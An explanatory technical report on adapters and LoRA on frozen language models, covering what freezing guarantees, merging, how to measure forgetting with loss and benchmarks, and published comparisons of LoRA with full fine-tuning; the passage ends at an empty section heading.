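# Adapters on frozen pre-trained models: what the base model keeps and what combining adapters does to it

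## What an adapter is and what freezing the base model guarantees

An adapter is a small module that developers attach to an already trained neural network and train while the network's original weights stay fixed. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Image models have adapters too, but most current work concerns language models built as transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. Adapters take little compute to train and little space to store, and they seem to leave the underlying model intact. Whether a model can lose abilities when none of its original weights change depends on what the adapter does inside the model and on what one means by an unchanged model.

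### Fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of general text, usually by making it predict hidden or upcoming words. The resulting network is the base model. Developers then adapt it to a narrower job, such as translating medical leaflets or turning questions into database queries. Researchers call this transfer, and the narrower job is the target task.

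The straightforward method is full fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the target task and lets every weight change. It works well, but each task needs its own complete copy of the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated the storage this would take for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. One copy takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned versions would take about 35 terabytes. A hundred of their proposed adapters and one shared base model would take about 354 gigabytes.

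Full fine-tuning can also destroy abilities, because a network trained on something new tends to lose what it could do before. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in 1989, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve old and new abilities, and fine-tuning adjusts them only to reduce errors on the target task, even if that makes the model worse at other tasks.

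Fine-tuning a whole model can erase almost all of its accuracy on the original task. In *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) started with an image classifier that scored about 60% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. After they fine-tuned all of it to tell 100 aircraft variants apart, it scored 60.3% on the aircraft and 1.1% on ImageNet. When they fine-tuned it on photographs of house numbers instead, its ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.2%, close to guessing.

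The same paper introduced the residual adapter, which later adapters for text build on. The adapter is a small bank of linear filters, α, inserted into a network whose large filter banks stay fixed. It computes x + α∗x, where x is the signal passing through and ∗ is the filtering operation, so if every entry of α is zero, it outputs x unchanged. The inserted filters had roughly a ninth as many parameters (trainable numbers) as the fixed ones, so a network for ten sets of images was twice the size of the original instead of ten times.

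With adapters, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 59.2% after adaptation to each of the nine other image sets, because the network does not use the aircraft adapter, for example, when it classifies an ImageNet photograph. The network receives a label for the kind of image and loads the matching adapter parameters. When Rebuffi and colleagues withheld the label and had a small separate network predict it, the prediction was right 99.8% of the time. The experiment shows that the old ability can be recovered reliably, but it does not test how the network handles an ImageNet photograph while the aircraft adapter is in place. Language models are often used in the equivalent situation, since a user may ask an adapted model about anything.

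### The bottleneck adapter, step by step

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues brought the idea to language models with the bottleneck adapter, described in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019). The survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024) credits them with the first adapter for transfer learning in natural language processing.

For each word or word fragment, a transformer layer passes on a list of numbers called an activation. Write it h, and let d be its length (its width). The adapter does the following to it:

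1. A matrix D compresses h from d numbers to a much smaller number, m. This is the bottleneck.
2. A nonlinear function f acts on each of the m numbers. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.
3. A matrix U expands the result back to d numbers.
4. The module adds this to the h it started from.

In one line:

h′ = h + U f(D h)

The lone h on the right is the residual path. It carries the original activation to the output whatever U and D do, so the adapter only has to learn a correction. Training starts with U and D near zero, so the module is nearly an identity function and the adapted model starts out behaving almost like the base model. Houlsby and colleagues drew the starting weights from a distribution with standard deviation 0.01. They found that smaller standard deviations worked as well, while much larger ones hurt performance and could make training fail.

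The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention, which lets each word's activation draw on those of other words, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. Houlsby and colleagues put one adapter after each part, just before the layer adds that part's input back in. Other placements have since become standard options. AdapterHub's *Adapter Methods*, the documentation of an adapter software library, lists a version with a single adapter after the feed-forward part and another whose adapter runs in parallel with the original layers. According to the 2024 survey, the single adapter performs about as well as the original pair with half as many modules.

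The size is easy to work out. D and U each hold m × d numbers, and there are m + d bias terms (constants added after each multiplication), which gives 2md + d + m. With d = 768, the width of the 2018 model BERT in its smaller version, and m = 64:

2 × 64 × 768 + 768 + 64 = 99,136

Two such modules in each of the model's 12 layers add about 2.4 million parameters, or about 2% of the model. In 2019, Houlsby and colleagues reported that adapters came close to full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The larger BERT averaged 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. Covering all nine tests with adapters took 1.3 times the parameters of one BERT, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning.

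Removing the trained adapters from any single layer lowered accuracy by at most about 2%. Removing all of them lowered the model's score to what it would get by always giving the most common answer. The small changes that adapters make in successive layers add up to a large change in what the model does.

### LoRA and the directions of a matrix

Most adapters on recent language models are of another type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021. Instead of inserting a new module into the sequence of layers, LoRA works alongside a weight matrix that is already there. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W with d₁ rows and d₂ columns. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds a second route:

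output = W h + (α/r) B A h

A has r rows and d₂ columns, B has d₁ rows and r columns, and r is a small number, such as 4 or 16. Training changes only A and B. The developer sets the scaling constant α/r in advance (this α is unrelated to the filters in the 2017 paper). This constant and the trained values of A and B determine the update strength, which is the size of the change to W. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

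The number r limits the rank of the update, and rank needs some explanation. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece takes the part of the input h that lies along a direction v, multiplies its size by a strength σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The directions are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values. A matrix might triple whatever lies along its strongest input direction and halve whatever lies along a weak one. The number of pieces with nonzero strength is the matrix's rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have rank 4,096, but a LoRA update with r = 16 has rank at most 16, however long it trains.

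That limit is where the saving comes from. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and r = 16, the adapter holds

4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

numbers, against 16,777,216 (about 16.8 million) in the full matrix, a ratio of 1 to 128.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, even though the model's own matrices do not. Their results on GPT-3, with LoRA on two of the attention matrices in each layer, were largely consistent with this. For turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.8% at rank 8 and 73.5% at rank 64, all within the noise, and full fine-tuning reached 73.8%. They did not expect the pattern to hold everywhere, and wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly beat a low-rank update if the target task were in a language other than the one used in pre-training.

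An update with few parameters is not necessarily small. Hu and colleagues measured one of GPT-3's attention matrices and the LoRA updates to it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix measured 61.95 and the rank-4 update 6.91, about a ninth as much. The rank-64 update, with sixteen times the parameters, measured only 3.57.

### Folding an update into the weights

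LoRA's second route contains no nonlinear function. For every possible h, therefore,

W h + (α/r) B A h = (W + (α/r) B A) h

and a developer can compute the matrix in brackets once, store it in place of W and drop the second route. This is merging in its simplest form, with one adapter. The merged model has the same number of weights as the base model and runs at the same speed. To undo the merge, the developer subtracts the update again.

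A bottleneck adapter does not allow this, because f, which sits between D and U, keeps the correction from being proportional to h. ReLU sets different bottleneck numbers to zero for different activations, so no single fixed matrix can reproduce the module. Without f, the formula would be h + U D h, and a developer could fold it into the matrix before it. With f, the module has to stay in the model and run each time. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2, a smaller and older model. With one short input at a time, a forward pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapter layers and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the design. With 32 inputs at once, the slowdown was only 2 to 3%.

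The speed penalty matters less here than how each kind of adapter can be analyzed and combined. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix, so researchers can study it by comparing the matrix's singular vectors before and after, and can add several such changes together. A bottleneck adapter changes activations, and the size and direction of the change depend on the activation. When two bottleneck adapters are stacked in the same layer, they act in sequence, and the second receives the first one's output.

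The terminology obscures this difference. Hu and colleagues used "adapter" only for inserted layers and contrasted LoRA with them. *Adapters* (2023), which presents the AdapterHub library, uses the word for any method that is parameter-efficient and modular, and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* documentation uses it for all the extra parameters trained on top of a model. This report uses "adapter" in the broad sense, which is now usual, to mean both types, but a result obtained on one may not carry over to the other.

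### What "intact" can mean

Early papers confidently claimed that adapters avoid forgetting. Houlsby and colleagues wrote that an adapted model "has perfect memory of previous tasks" because tasks do not interact and the shared parameters stay frozen. *Hyper-X* (Üstün, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) states that keeping the pre-trained weights fixed "prevents catastrophic forgetting". The introduction to PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used library for training adapters, says that users do "not have to worry about catastrophic forgetting". These claims hold for the stored weights of the base model, but nothing guarantees them for the model's behaviour or for the weights of a merged model.

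Training an adapter updates only the adapter's parameters, so the base model's stored weights do not change. Removing the adapter therefore restores the base model exactly, with all its abilities. This is the only real guarantee that freezing provides, and it is valuable because a failed adaptation does no permanent damage and many adapters can share one base model. Hugging Face's *LoRA* manual page describes a single PEFT command that unloads the adapter and returns the base model.

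Even this guarantee assumes that the adapter is the only thing that changed, and common set-ups break the assumption:

- Houlsby and colleagues also trained the model's layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale activations, and a new output layer for each task. Removing only the bottleneck modules leaves those behind. The originals have to go back in as well.
- PEFT can train the model's bias terms along with LoRA. MindNLP, whose documentation carries the same reference text, notes that a model trained this way does not produce the base model's output even with the adapter disabled.
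- Some LoRA variants alter the base weights before training begins, to give the adapter a better starting point. Hugging Face's manual lists OLoRA and LoRA-GA among them.
- Batch-normalisation layers, found in many image models, keep running averages that drift during training although nobody trains them, according to Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page. The same page advises users to expect small rounding errors after merging an adapter into a quantized model, one whose weights are stored at reduced precision.

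Keeping an untouched copy of the base model deals with all of these. Comparing its outputs with those of the adapted model with the adapter switched off would expose most mistakes.

With the adapter switched on, the model can behave differently even though its base weights are frozen. Each frozen layer computes the same function as before, but a correction in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and pre-training fitted those layers' weights to the original activations. In principle, the output can change for any input, including inputs unrelated to the target task.

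Low rank does not prevent this. In the example with width 4,096 and r = 16, the adapter leaves the matrix's output unchanged for any activation with no component along the 16 directions in A. Such activations fill a space of at least 4,080 dimensions, but a real activation will almost always have some small component outside it. The rank alone does not determine how large the resulting change is or whether it affects something the model needs.

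The training procedure doesn't protect the model's behaviour on text outside the target task either. The *Adapters* paper defines training as finding the new parameter values that minimise the loss, the measure of error, on the target data while the original weights stay fixed. This loss includes no other text. Freezing limits the changes training can make, but as in full fine-tuning, only the loss on the target task determines which changes it makes.

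Measurements confirm that activations change. He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, compared BERT's activations before and after training with bottleneck adapters, using 5,000 word fragments from each task's test material. Adapters shifted the activations less than full fine-tuning did at every layer, and most of the shift was in the upper layers. They took this as evidence that adapters reduce forgetting, but the evidence is indirect because they compared activations on the target task's own text, and forgetting concerns other text. More direct tests have found losses with both bottleneck adapters and LoRA. Cooper Stickland, Bérard and Nikoulina (2021), in *Multilingual Domain Adaptation for NMT*, found that a translation model with bottleneck adapters for medical text became much worse at translating into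 languages missing from the adapters' training data. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, reported settings under which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

Merging adds the adapter's update to the base weights, so the model uses the single matrix W + (α/r) B A and no longer stores W separately. Apart from rounding, the model behaves as it did with the adapter switched on. Whether the merge can be reversed depends on what the developer has kept. PEFT has one merging command that keeps the information needed to reverse the merge and another that discards the adapter from memory and returns a standalone model. Someone who receives only that standalone model cannot tell from its weights which part came from pre-training and which from the adapter. To recover the base model, they need either the original weights or a saved copy of the update to subtract.

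## Measuring what the base model has kept

To find out what survives while an adapter is switched on, a developer has to test the model before and after training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Score the base model on every test, using the same prompts, scoring code and numerical precision that the adapted model will get.
2. Choose the probes, which are tests of abilities outside the target task, before training starts.
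3. Train the adapter.
4. Run all the tests again with the adapter active. With the adapter switched off, they would only measure the base model a second time.
5. Report the gain on the target task and the losses on the probes together.

The last step matters because an adapter that has barely trained will pass any test of retention. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported both learning and retention for a range of adapter methods. A rank-8 LoRA adapter trained on maths raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on maths tests from 35.3% to 42.5%, but lowered its average on three general tests from 47.0% to 39.2%.

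The same paper reports the adapted models' scores on six further benchmarks but omits the base model's, so a reader can rank the methods without being able to tell how much performance each adapted model lost. A developer who plans to merge several adapters will need the before-and-after scores again, as the reference for each adapter on its own.

### The rise in loss on general text

The most sensitive measure of forgetting is how well the model predicts ordinary text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 4 in this case, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

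Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, define forgetting and learning with the same quantity:

forgetting = (1/|E|) Σ [L_after(d) − L_base(d)], summed over the domains d in E

learning = L_base(new) − L_after(new)

Here E is a set of |E| old domains, such as English prose and computer code. L_base and L_after are the losses on held-out text before and after training, and "new" is the target domain. Suppose the loss rises by 0.10 nats on English and by 0.04 on code. Forgetting is then (0.10 + 0.04)/2 = 0.07 nats, which means perplexity on the old domains is about 7% higher, since e^0.07 is about 1.07.

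Measured values vary widely. Han and colleagues, who worked mostly with full fine-tuning, measured forgetting in the small model Pythia-410M of 0.04 nats after training on maths and 0.66 after training on Korean, equivalent to increases in perplexity of 4% and 93%. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) trained LoRA adapters for coding and found smaller increases. Loss on 200 Wikipedia documents rose by 0.0016 nats in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 0.2% and 1.1% in perplexity.

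The average can hide differences between domains. Rises of 0.14 and zero also average 0.07, and an improvement in one domain can cancel a decline in another, so the figures for each domain belong in the report too. Average accuracy has the same problem. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports low average forgetting in a six-task LoRA experiment, but most of it came from one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

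Forgetting figures also depend on which text represents the old domains, so figures computed on different text are not comparable. Han and colleagues could sample the original pre-training text for models whose developers had published it, but had to use substitute text for the others.

### The benchmarks that recur

Loss on general text does not measure whether the model can still do anything in particular. For that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Seven of them appear again and again in work on adapters:

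| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short everyday scene from four options | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer the harder part of a set of multiple-choice school science questions | about 25% |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two people or things fits the blank in a sentence | 50% |
| MMLU | Answer four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | 25% |
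| GSM8K | Solve school-level maths word problems and give the final number | near 0 |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass a set of tests | near 0 |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length | does not apply |

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured forgetting as the average of the first three. This suited its target tasks, maths and programming. GSM8K can measure forgetting in a medical adapter but not in a maths adapter, because it tests the skill that adapter is trained on. A model used as an assistant also needs tests of whether it still refuses harmful requests.

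Leaving out tests can bias the result. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) trained models on maths problems, tested them on commonsense reasoning, and excluded the tests on which full fine-tuning caused negligible forgetting. This is reasonable for comparing how much forgetting two training algorithms cause, but not for checking an adapter, because an adapter can damage an ability that full fine-tuning does not harm.

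### How small a loss a benchmark can detect

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

HumanEval has 164 problems. At a score of 63%, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37/164), or about 3.8 percentage points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and at 71% its standard error is about 1.25 points. If a developer treats the scores before and after as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large, or 5.3 points on HumanEval and 1.8 on GSM8K. By convention, a difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as evidence, so on this calculation a developer can't detect a loss smaller than about 10 points with HumanEval.

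In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) trained an adapter on Qwen3-8B to write programs in FORM, an algebra language that particle physicists use. The adapter was trained with QLoRA, which is LoRA on a base model stored at reduced precision. After training, the model's scores fell from 63.4% to 62.8% on HumanEval, from 92.0% to 90.5% on GSM8K, and from 76.5% to 73.9% on MMLU. Chargeishvili concluded that QLoRA effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting.

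The HumanEval score fell by one problem, and the GSM8K score fell by three of the 200 problems used. Neither test was large enough to detect a moderate loss. MMLU, with 9,183 questions, was large enough to detect a small loss, and its score fell by a modest 2.6 points, about four times the standard error of the difference (about 0.6 points).

### Comparing answers question by question

Treating the two scores as independent wastes information, because both models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both, and that shared difficulty has nothing to do with the adapter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends working with the difference on each question. Let dᵢ be +1 if only the adapted model gets question i right, −1 if only the base model does, and 0 if they agree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026)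 gives the paired standard error, which in this notation is

√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / ((n − 1) n) )

where d̄ is the average difference. Questions on which the models agree add almost nothing to the sum.

In an invented example on HumanEval, the base model solves 104 problems and the adapted model solves 96, a drop of 4.9 points. The adapted model fails nine problems that the base model solved and solves one that the base model failed. The unpaired standard error is 5.4 points, so the drop looks like noise. The paired standard error is 1.9 points, and the drop is more than two and a half times that.

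With so few changed answers, an exact test is safer than a standard error. Chargeishvili used the exact version of McNemar's test to compare models on the FORM tasks. The test ignores questions on which the two models agree. If the adapter had made no difference, each remaining question would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one across ten questions would occur about 2% of the time. The test takes no extra computation, but the developer must have saved the result for each question as well as the totals.

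The formulas above understate the uncertainty when questions share a reading passage or when a question is answered more than once, because those answers are not independent. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for such comparisons that accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

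Running many probes also raises the chance of a false positive. With seven independent probes and a 5% false positive rate on each, there is about a 30% chance that at least one shows a significant change when nothing has changed. The *evalci* library adjusts for the number of comparisons.

### What loss and accuracy each miss

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong or back, so a model can become much less sure of its correct answers and keep the same score. Loss captures these changes in confidence. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) relies on loss rather than accuracy to distinguish several ways of restricting a LoRA update, because their effects differed only slightly.

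A single accuracy figure can also hide how many answers changed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports gains and losses separately for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B after it was trained on new facts. On MMLU, LoRA and full fine-tuning each learned 168 items, but LoRA forgot 176 and full fine-tuning forgot 188. The net losses were only 8 and 20 items, but each method had lost about a fifth of the items it could have forgotten.

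Loss on general text can also miss damage to instruction following. Encyclopaedia articles and web pages contain few examples of instructions being followed, so a model could predict them as well as before and still stop keeping to a word limit. The clearest evidence that adapters can harm this ability comes from *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models to learn clinical guidelines. With LoRA, scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 11.1 points in one set-up and 14.1 in the other. Of the five probes, IFEval showed the widest gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The medical and general-knowledge tests alone would have understated the damage.

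Benchmark scores can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a change of format look like lost knowledge. After Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on worked maths solutions with a rank-8 LoRA adapter, it scored 12.2% on WinoGrande. A model that had simply lost the ability should score about 50% by guessing, so this result suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in much of the output. The training solutions were up to 8,192 tokens long, and the main general tests used a context of 1,024, so long replies may have been cut off before the answer. The same model scored 55.7% when trained on maths by reinforcement learning instead.

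A user would notice either failure, but the remedies differ. Reading a few dozen raw answers is usually enough to tell them apart. Researchers should do this before reporting a large drop on a benchmark.

### Comparing two training methods

The tests so far compare one adapted model with its base model. It is harder to tell whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, or one adapter type less than another, because the answer depends on how far the researchers trained with each method.

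The first safeguard is matched fit, which means comparing models that perform equally well on the target task. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less, so it may have forgotten less only because it had trained less. Shuttleworth and colleagues controlled for this by matching fit, and LoRA still forgot less in most of their comparisons, though not at large learning rates.

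The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, needs separate tuning for each method. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, searched over settings for plain LoRA and nine of its variants and found that different methods worked best at different rates. At their own best rates, all ten reached peak scores within 1 to 2% of one another. If methods are compared at a single shared rate, a variant can score highest just because that rate suits it.

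The learning rate affects how much the base model retains, even when the score on the target task hardly changes. Li and colleagues tuned LoRA adapters of three sizes on Qwen2.5-7B for maths. The rank-7 adapter, trained at a learning rate of 0.001, scored 83.1% on GSM8K and raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.024 nats. The rank-14 adapter, trained at 0.00001, scored 83.2% and raised the loss by 0.002 nats. Rank probably explains little of this difference, since the rank-28 adapter, also trained at a low learning rate, caused little forgetting. Choosing the learning rate by target accuracy alone can therefore lead to far more forgetting without improving accuracy.

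Repeated training runs are needed to measure how much scores vary with the random seed, which a larger test set can't do. The seed sets the adapter's starting values, the order of the examples, or both. In Li and colleagues' maths experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the GSM8K scores from three runs of the smallest LoRA adapter had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, nearly as much as the 1.25 points from the choice of questions. A paired test on a single run accounts only for the choice of questions, so another run might reverse the result.

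The data for choosing settings must also be separate from the data for the final score. Li and colleagues picked learning rates on a development set of 1,000 GSM8K problems, then tested on the official 1,319 test problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, five of the six methods scored about 91 to 93% on the development set and the sixth scored 90%, but all six scored about 83% on the test set. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no such gap. Qwen's pre-training data may have contained some of the development problems. Whatever the cause, publishing the development score would have overstated the result by several points.

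Few published comparisons clearly meet these standards. Li and colleagues reviewed the papers behind the methods in Hugging Face's PEFT library, using the versions available by 26 September 2026, and found 64 with a comparison between trained methods:

| Control, for both the new method and its main rival | Papers that document it, of 64 |
|---|---|
| Repeated training runs, with the uncertainty they produce | 9 |
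| Learning rate chosen on validation data from at least three candidates | 7 |
| Candidate learning rates stated | 13 |
| Same model and data, comparable training, and matched modules and adapter sizes | 25 |

No paper documented all four controls in one comparison. These counts cover only what the papers report, and most of the remaining cases were unclear, so some researchers may have taken precautions that they did not write down. The reviewers found only five papers that plainly departed from the first control and four that departed from the second. They also relied on AI-assisted reading, and a library's contents are not a random sample of research. Lee and colleagues separately surveyed a different set, also of 64 studies, and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate.

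These choices may already have produced conflicting results. Huang and colleagues found that orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates a weight matrix instead of adding to it, best balanced learning and retention. They used one learning rate for all adapter methods, ran each method once, and measured retention with benchmark scores. Li and colleagues tuned each method separately, ran three seeds, and measured retention in language models by loss. They found that plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. The two groups also trained on different data, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the disagreement.

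## Adapters against full fine-tuning: what the comparisons found

Most comparisons published up to 2024 found that adapters damage a model's existing abilities less than full fine-tuning does, and many researchers came to expect LoRA to learn less and forget less. Three comparisons from 2026 did not find less forgetting with LoRA. In one, a model trained on Brazilian clinical guidelines forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In another, a small model taught new facts forgot about the same amount with either method. In the third, LoRA damaged a reasoning model's programming skill more than full fine-tuning did. These studies differ in their models, data, settings and tests, so it takes some work to tell which differences caused the conflicting results.

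### Bottleneck adapters in BERT and RoBERTa

In 2021, He and colleagues compared bottleneck adapters with full fine-tuning on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. As evidence that adapters keep more of the base model, they reported that BERT's activations shifted less with adapters than with full fine-tuning. To measure the shift, they computed the similarity between the activations of every pair of tokens, once before training and once after, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A model can change a lot on this measure without losing an ability, or lose one after a small change.

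On the target tasks, adapters helped most when data was scarce. He et al. trained RoBERTa on eight classification tasks with five random seeds. Adapters scored higher than full fine-tuning on all four tasks with fewer than 5,000 training examples, by 1.9 points on average. On the four tasks with 20,000 to 180,000 examples, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. He et al. attributed the small-data advantage to overfitting, because full fine-tuning adjusts so many weights that it can fit accidental features of a small dataset.

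The advantage is less secure than the average suggests. On the two smallest datasets, scores varied more between seeds than between methods. In a further test on BERT with 1,000 examples per task, full fine-tuning averaged 69.9 and adapters of a fixed width averaged 71.2. Choosing the width separately for each task raised the adapters' average to 72.4, so about half of the total gain over full fine-tuning came from that extra tuning.

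Recent work has added little on bottleneck adapters, since all the 2026 studies discussed below trained LoRA adapters. The evidence for better retention with bottleneck adapters than with full fine-tuning still comes largely from activation measurements in models much smaller than those now in use.

### LoRA on code and mathematics

The expectation about LoRA comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 study that adapted Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, to programming and to mathematics. The study used two kinds of training for each subject. In continued pre-training, the model trained on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python files or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it trained on questions with worked answers, about 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics.

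They trained LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, adapted all the attention and feed-forward matrices, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They measured learning with HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for maths. They measured retention by averaging scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, which test commonsense and science.

| Training data | Target test, LoRA | Target test, full fine-tuning | Retention tests, LoRA | Retention tests, full fine-tuning |
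|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python files | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Programming questions | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Maths questions | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

All scores are percentages. The target scores are each method's best. LoRA has rank 256, except in the retention score for programming questions, where it has rank 64. The retention scores come from particular points in training, so the target and retention scores in a row do not always describe the same model.

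LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning in continued pre-training, even at the highest rank. After 20 billion tokens of Python, it scored about as well as full fine-tuning had after 4 billion. In instruction tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 256. At the more usual ranks of 16 and 64, it still fell short in programming, scoring 35.8% and 41.7% after four epochs (passes through the data).

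Models fully fine-tuned on code scored 7 to 10 points lower on the three general tests than models trained on code with LoRA. For maths, the difference was less than one point.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also plots how much each method learned against how much it forgot, for every length of training. LoRA usually offered the better trade-off for code, but full fine-tuning did for maths. When trained on web pages, full fine-tuning scored much higher than LoRA on GSM8K without forgetting more. The paper's title therefore describes the code results much better than the maths results. LoRA models with higher ranks both learned more and forgot more, so the choice of rank partly determines the balance between the two.

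### Comparing models with equal accuracy

Shuttleworth and colleagues used matched fit to test whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions are duplicates or whether one sentence follows from another. They trained LoRA at six ranks from 1 to 64.

On four of the tasks, every LoRA model scored within 1.1 points of full fine-tuning. The gaps were larger on the two commonsense tasks. On WinoGrande, for example, LoRA at rank 64 scored 62.1% and full fine-tuning scored 65.8%.

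Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting on text sampled from RoBERTa's pre-training data. RoBERTa predicts hidden words, so they used a loss that rises as the model gives the correct hidden words less probability. Full fine-tuning raised this loss more than LoRA did on all six tasks. The models had been trained to equal accuracy, so LoRA's lower forgetting is not just a side effect of learning less. However, this comparison covers only one small model and short classification tasks. They also analysed the Llama-2 models from the 2024 study, but those had not been trained to equal accuracy.

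In the main exception, from the same paper, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. After five epochs the models had similar accuracy, but those trained at higher learning rates had forgotten more, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Forgetting also kept growing within a run after accuracy had stopped improving. They traced the forgetting to intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions in the adapted matrices that resemble none of the base model's.

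The sweep varied only LoRA's learning rate, while the full fine-tuning baseline ran at a single conventional rate. The experiment therefore shows that LoRA can lose its advantage when poorly tuned, but not which method is more sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate.

### Brazilian clinical guidelines

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* reports the clearest result against LoRA. The researchers wanted to teach Brazil's 178 official clinical guidelines to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They had other language models rewrite the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles and question-answer pairs. They made one version of this training set with a single model, which produced about 18 million tokens, and another with four models, which produced about 70 million.

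The adapted models were tested on true-or-false statements about the guidelines and on open questions. Five outside tests measured retention: three sets of medical questions in Portuguese, Brazilian university entrance exams, and IFEval.

| Model | Clinical true or false | Clinical open questions | Average of five outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 27.9 | 68.8 |
| Smaller set, full fine-tuning | 69.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
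| Smaller set, LoRA | 67.2 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Larger set, full fine-tuning | 71.1 | 86.3 | 64.1 |
| Larger set, LoRA | 70.3 | 77.1 | 61.1 |

With the smaller set, LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning. The gaps of 2.4 and 1.1 points on the clinical tests could be due to chance, given 890 statements and 445 questions. With learning roughly matched, LoRA lost 6.0 points on the outside tests, while full fine-tuning lost 1.9. With the larger set, LoRA learned clearly less and still forgot more. It scored below full fine-tuning on each of the five outside tests in both versions.

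The paper reports one score per method, with no repeated runs, although ten results in the same direction are unlikely to come from one unlucky run on one test. More seriously, it does not give LoRA's rank, scaling constant or learning rate for this comparison. Shuttleworth and colleagues had shown that a high learning rate can produce the same pattern, so a reader cannot tell whether LoRA itself or a poor setting caused the result. The paper suggests that intruder dimensions were responsible but reports no analysis of the weight matrices.

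They also tried full fine-tuning with general web text mixed in at a one-to-one ratio. On the smaller set, this limited the outside loss to 1.4 points but lowered the score on the true-or-false test by about 6 points.

### New facts in a small model

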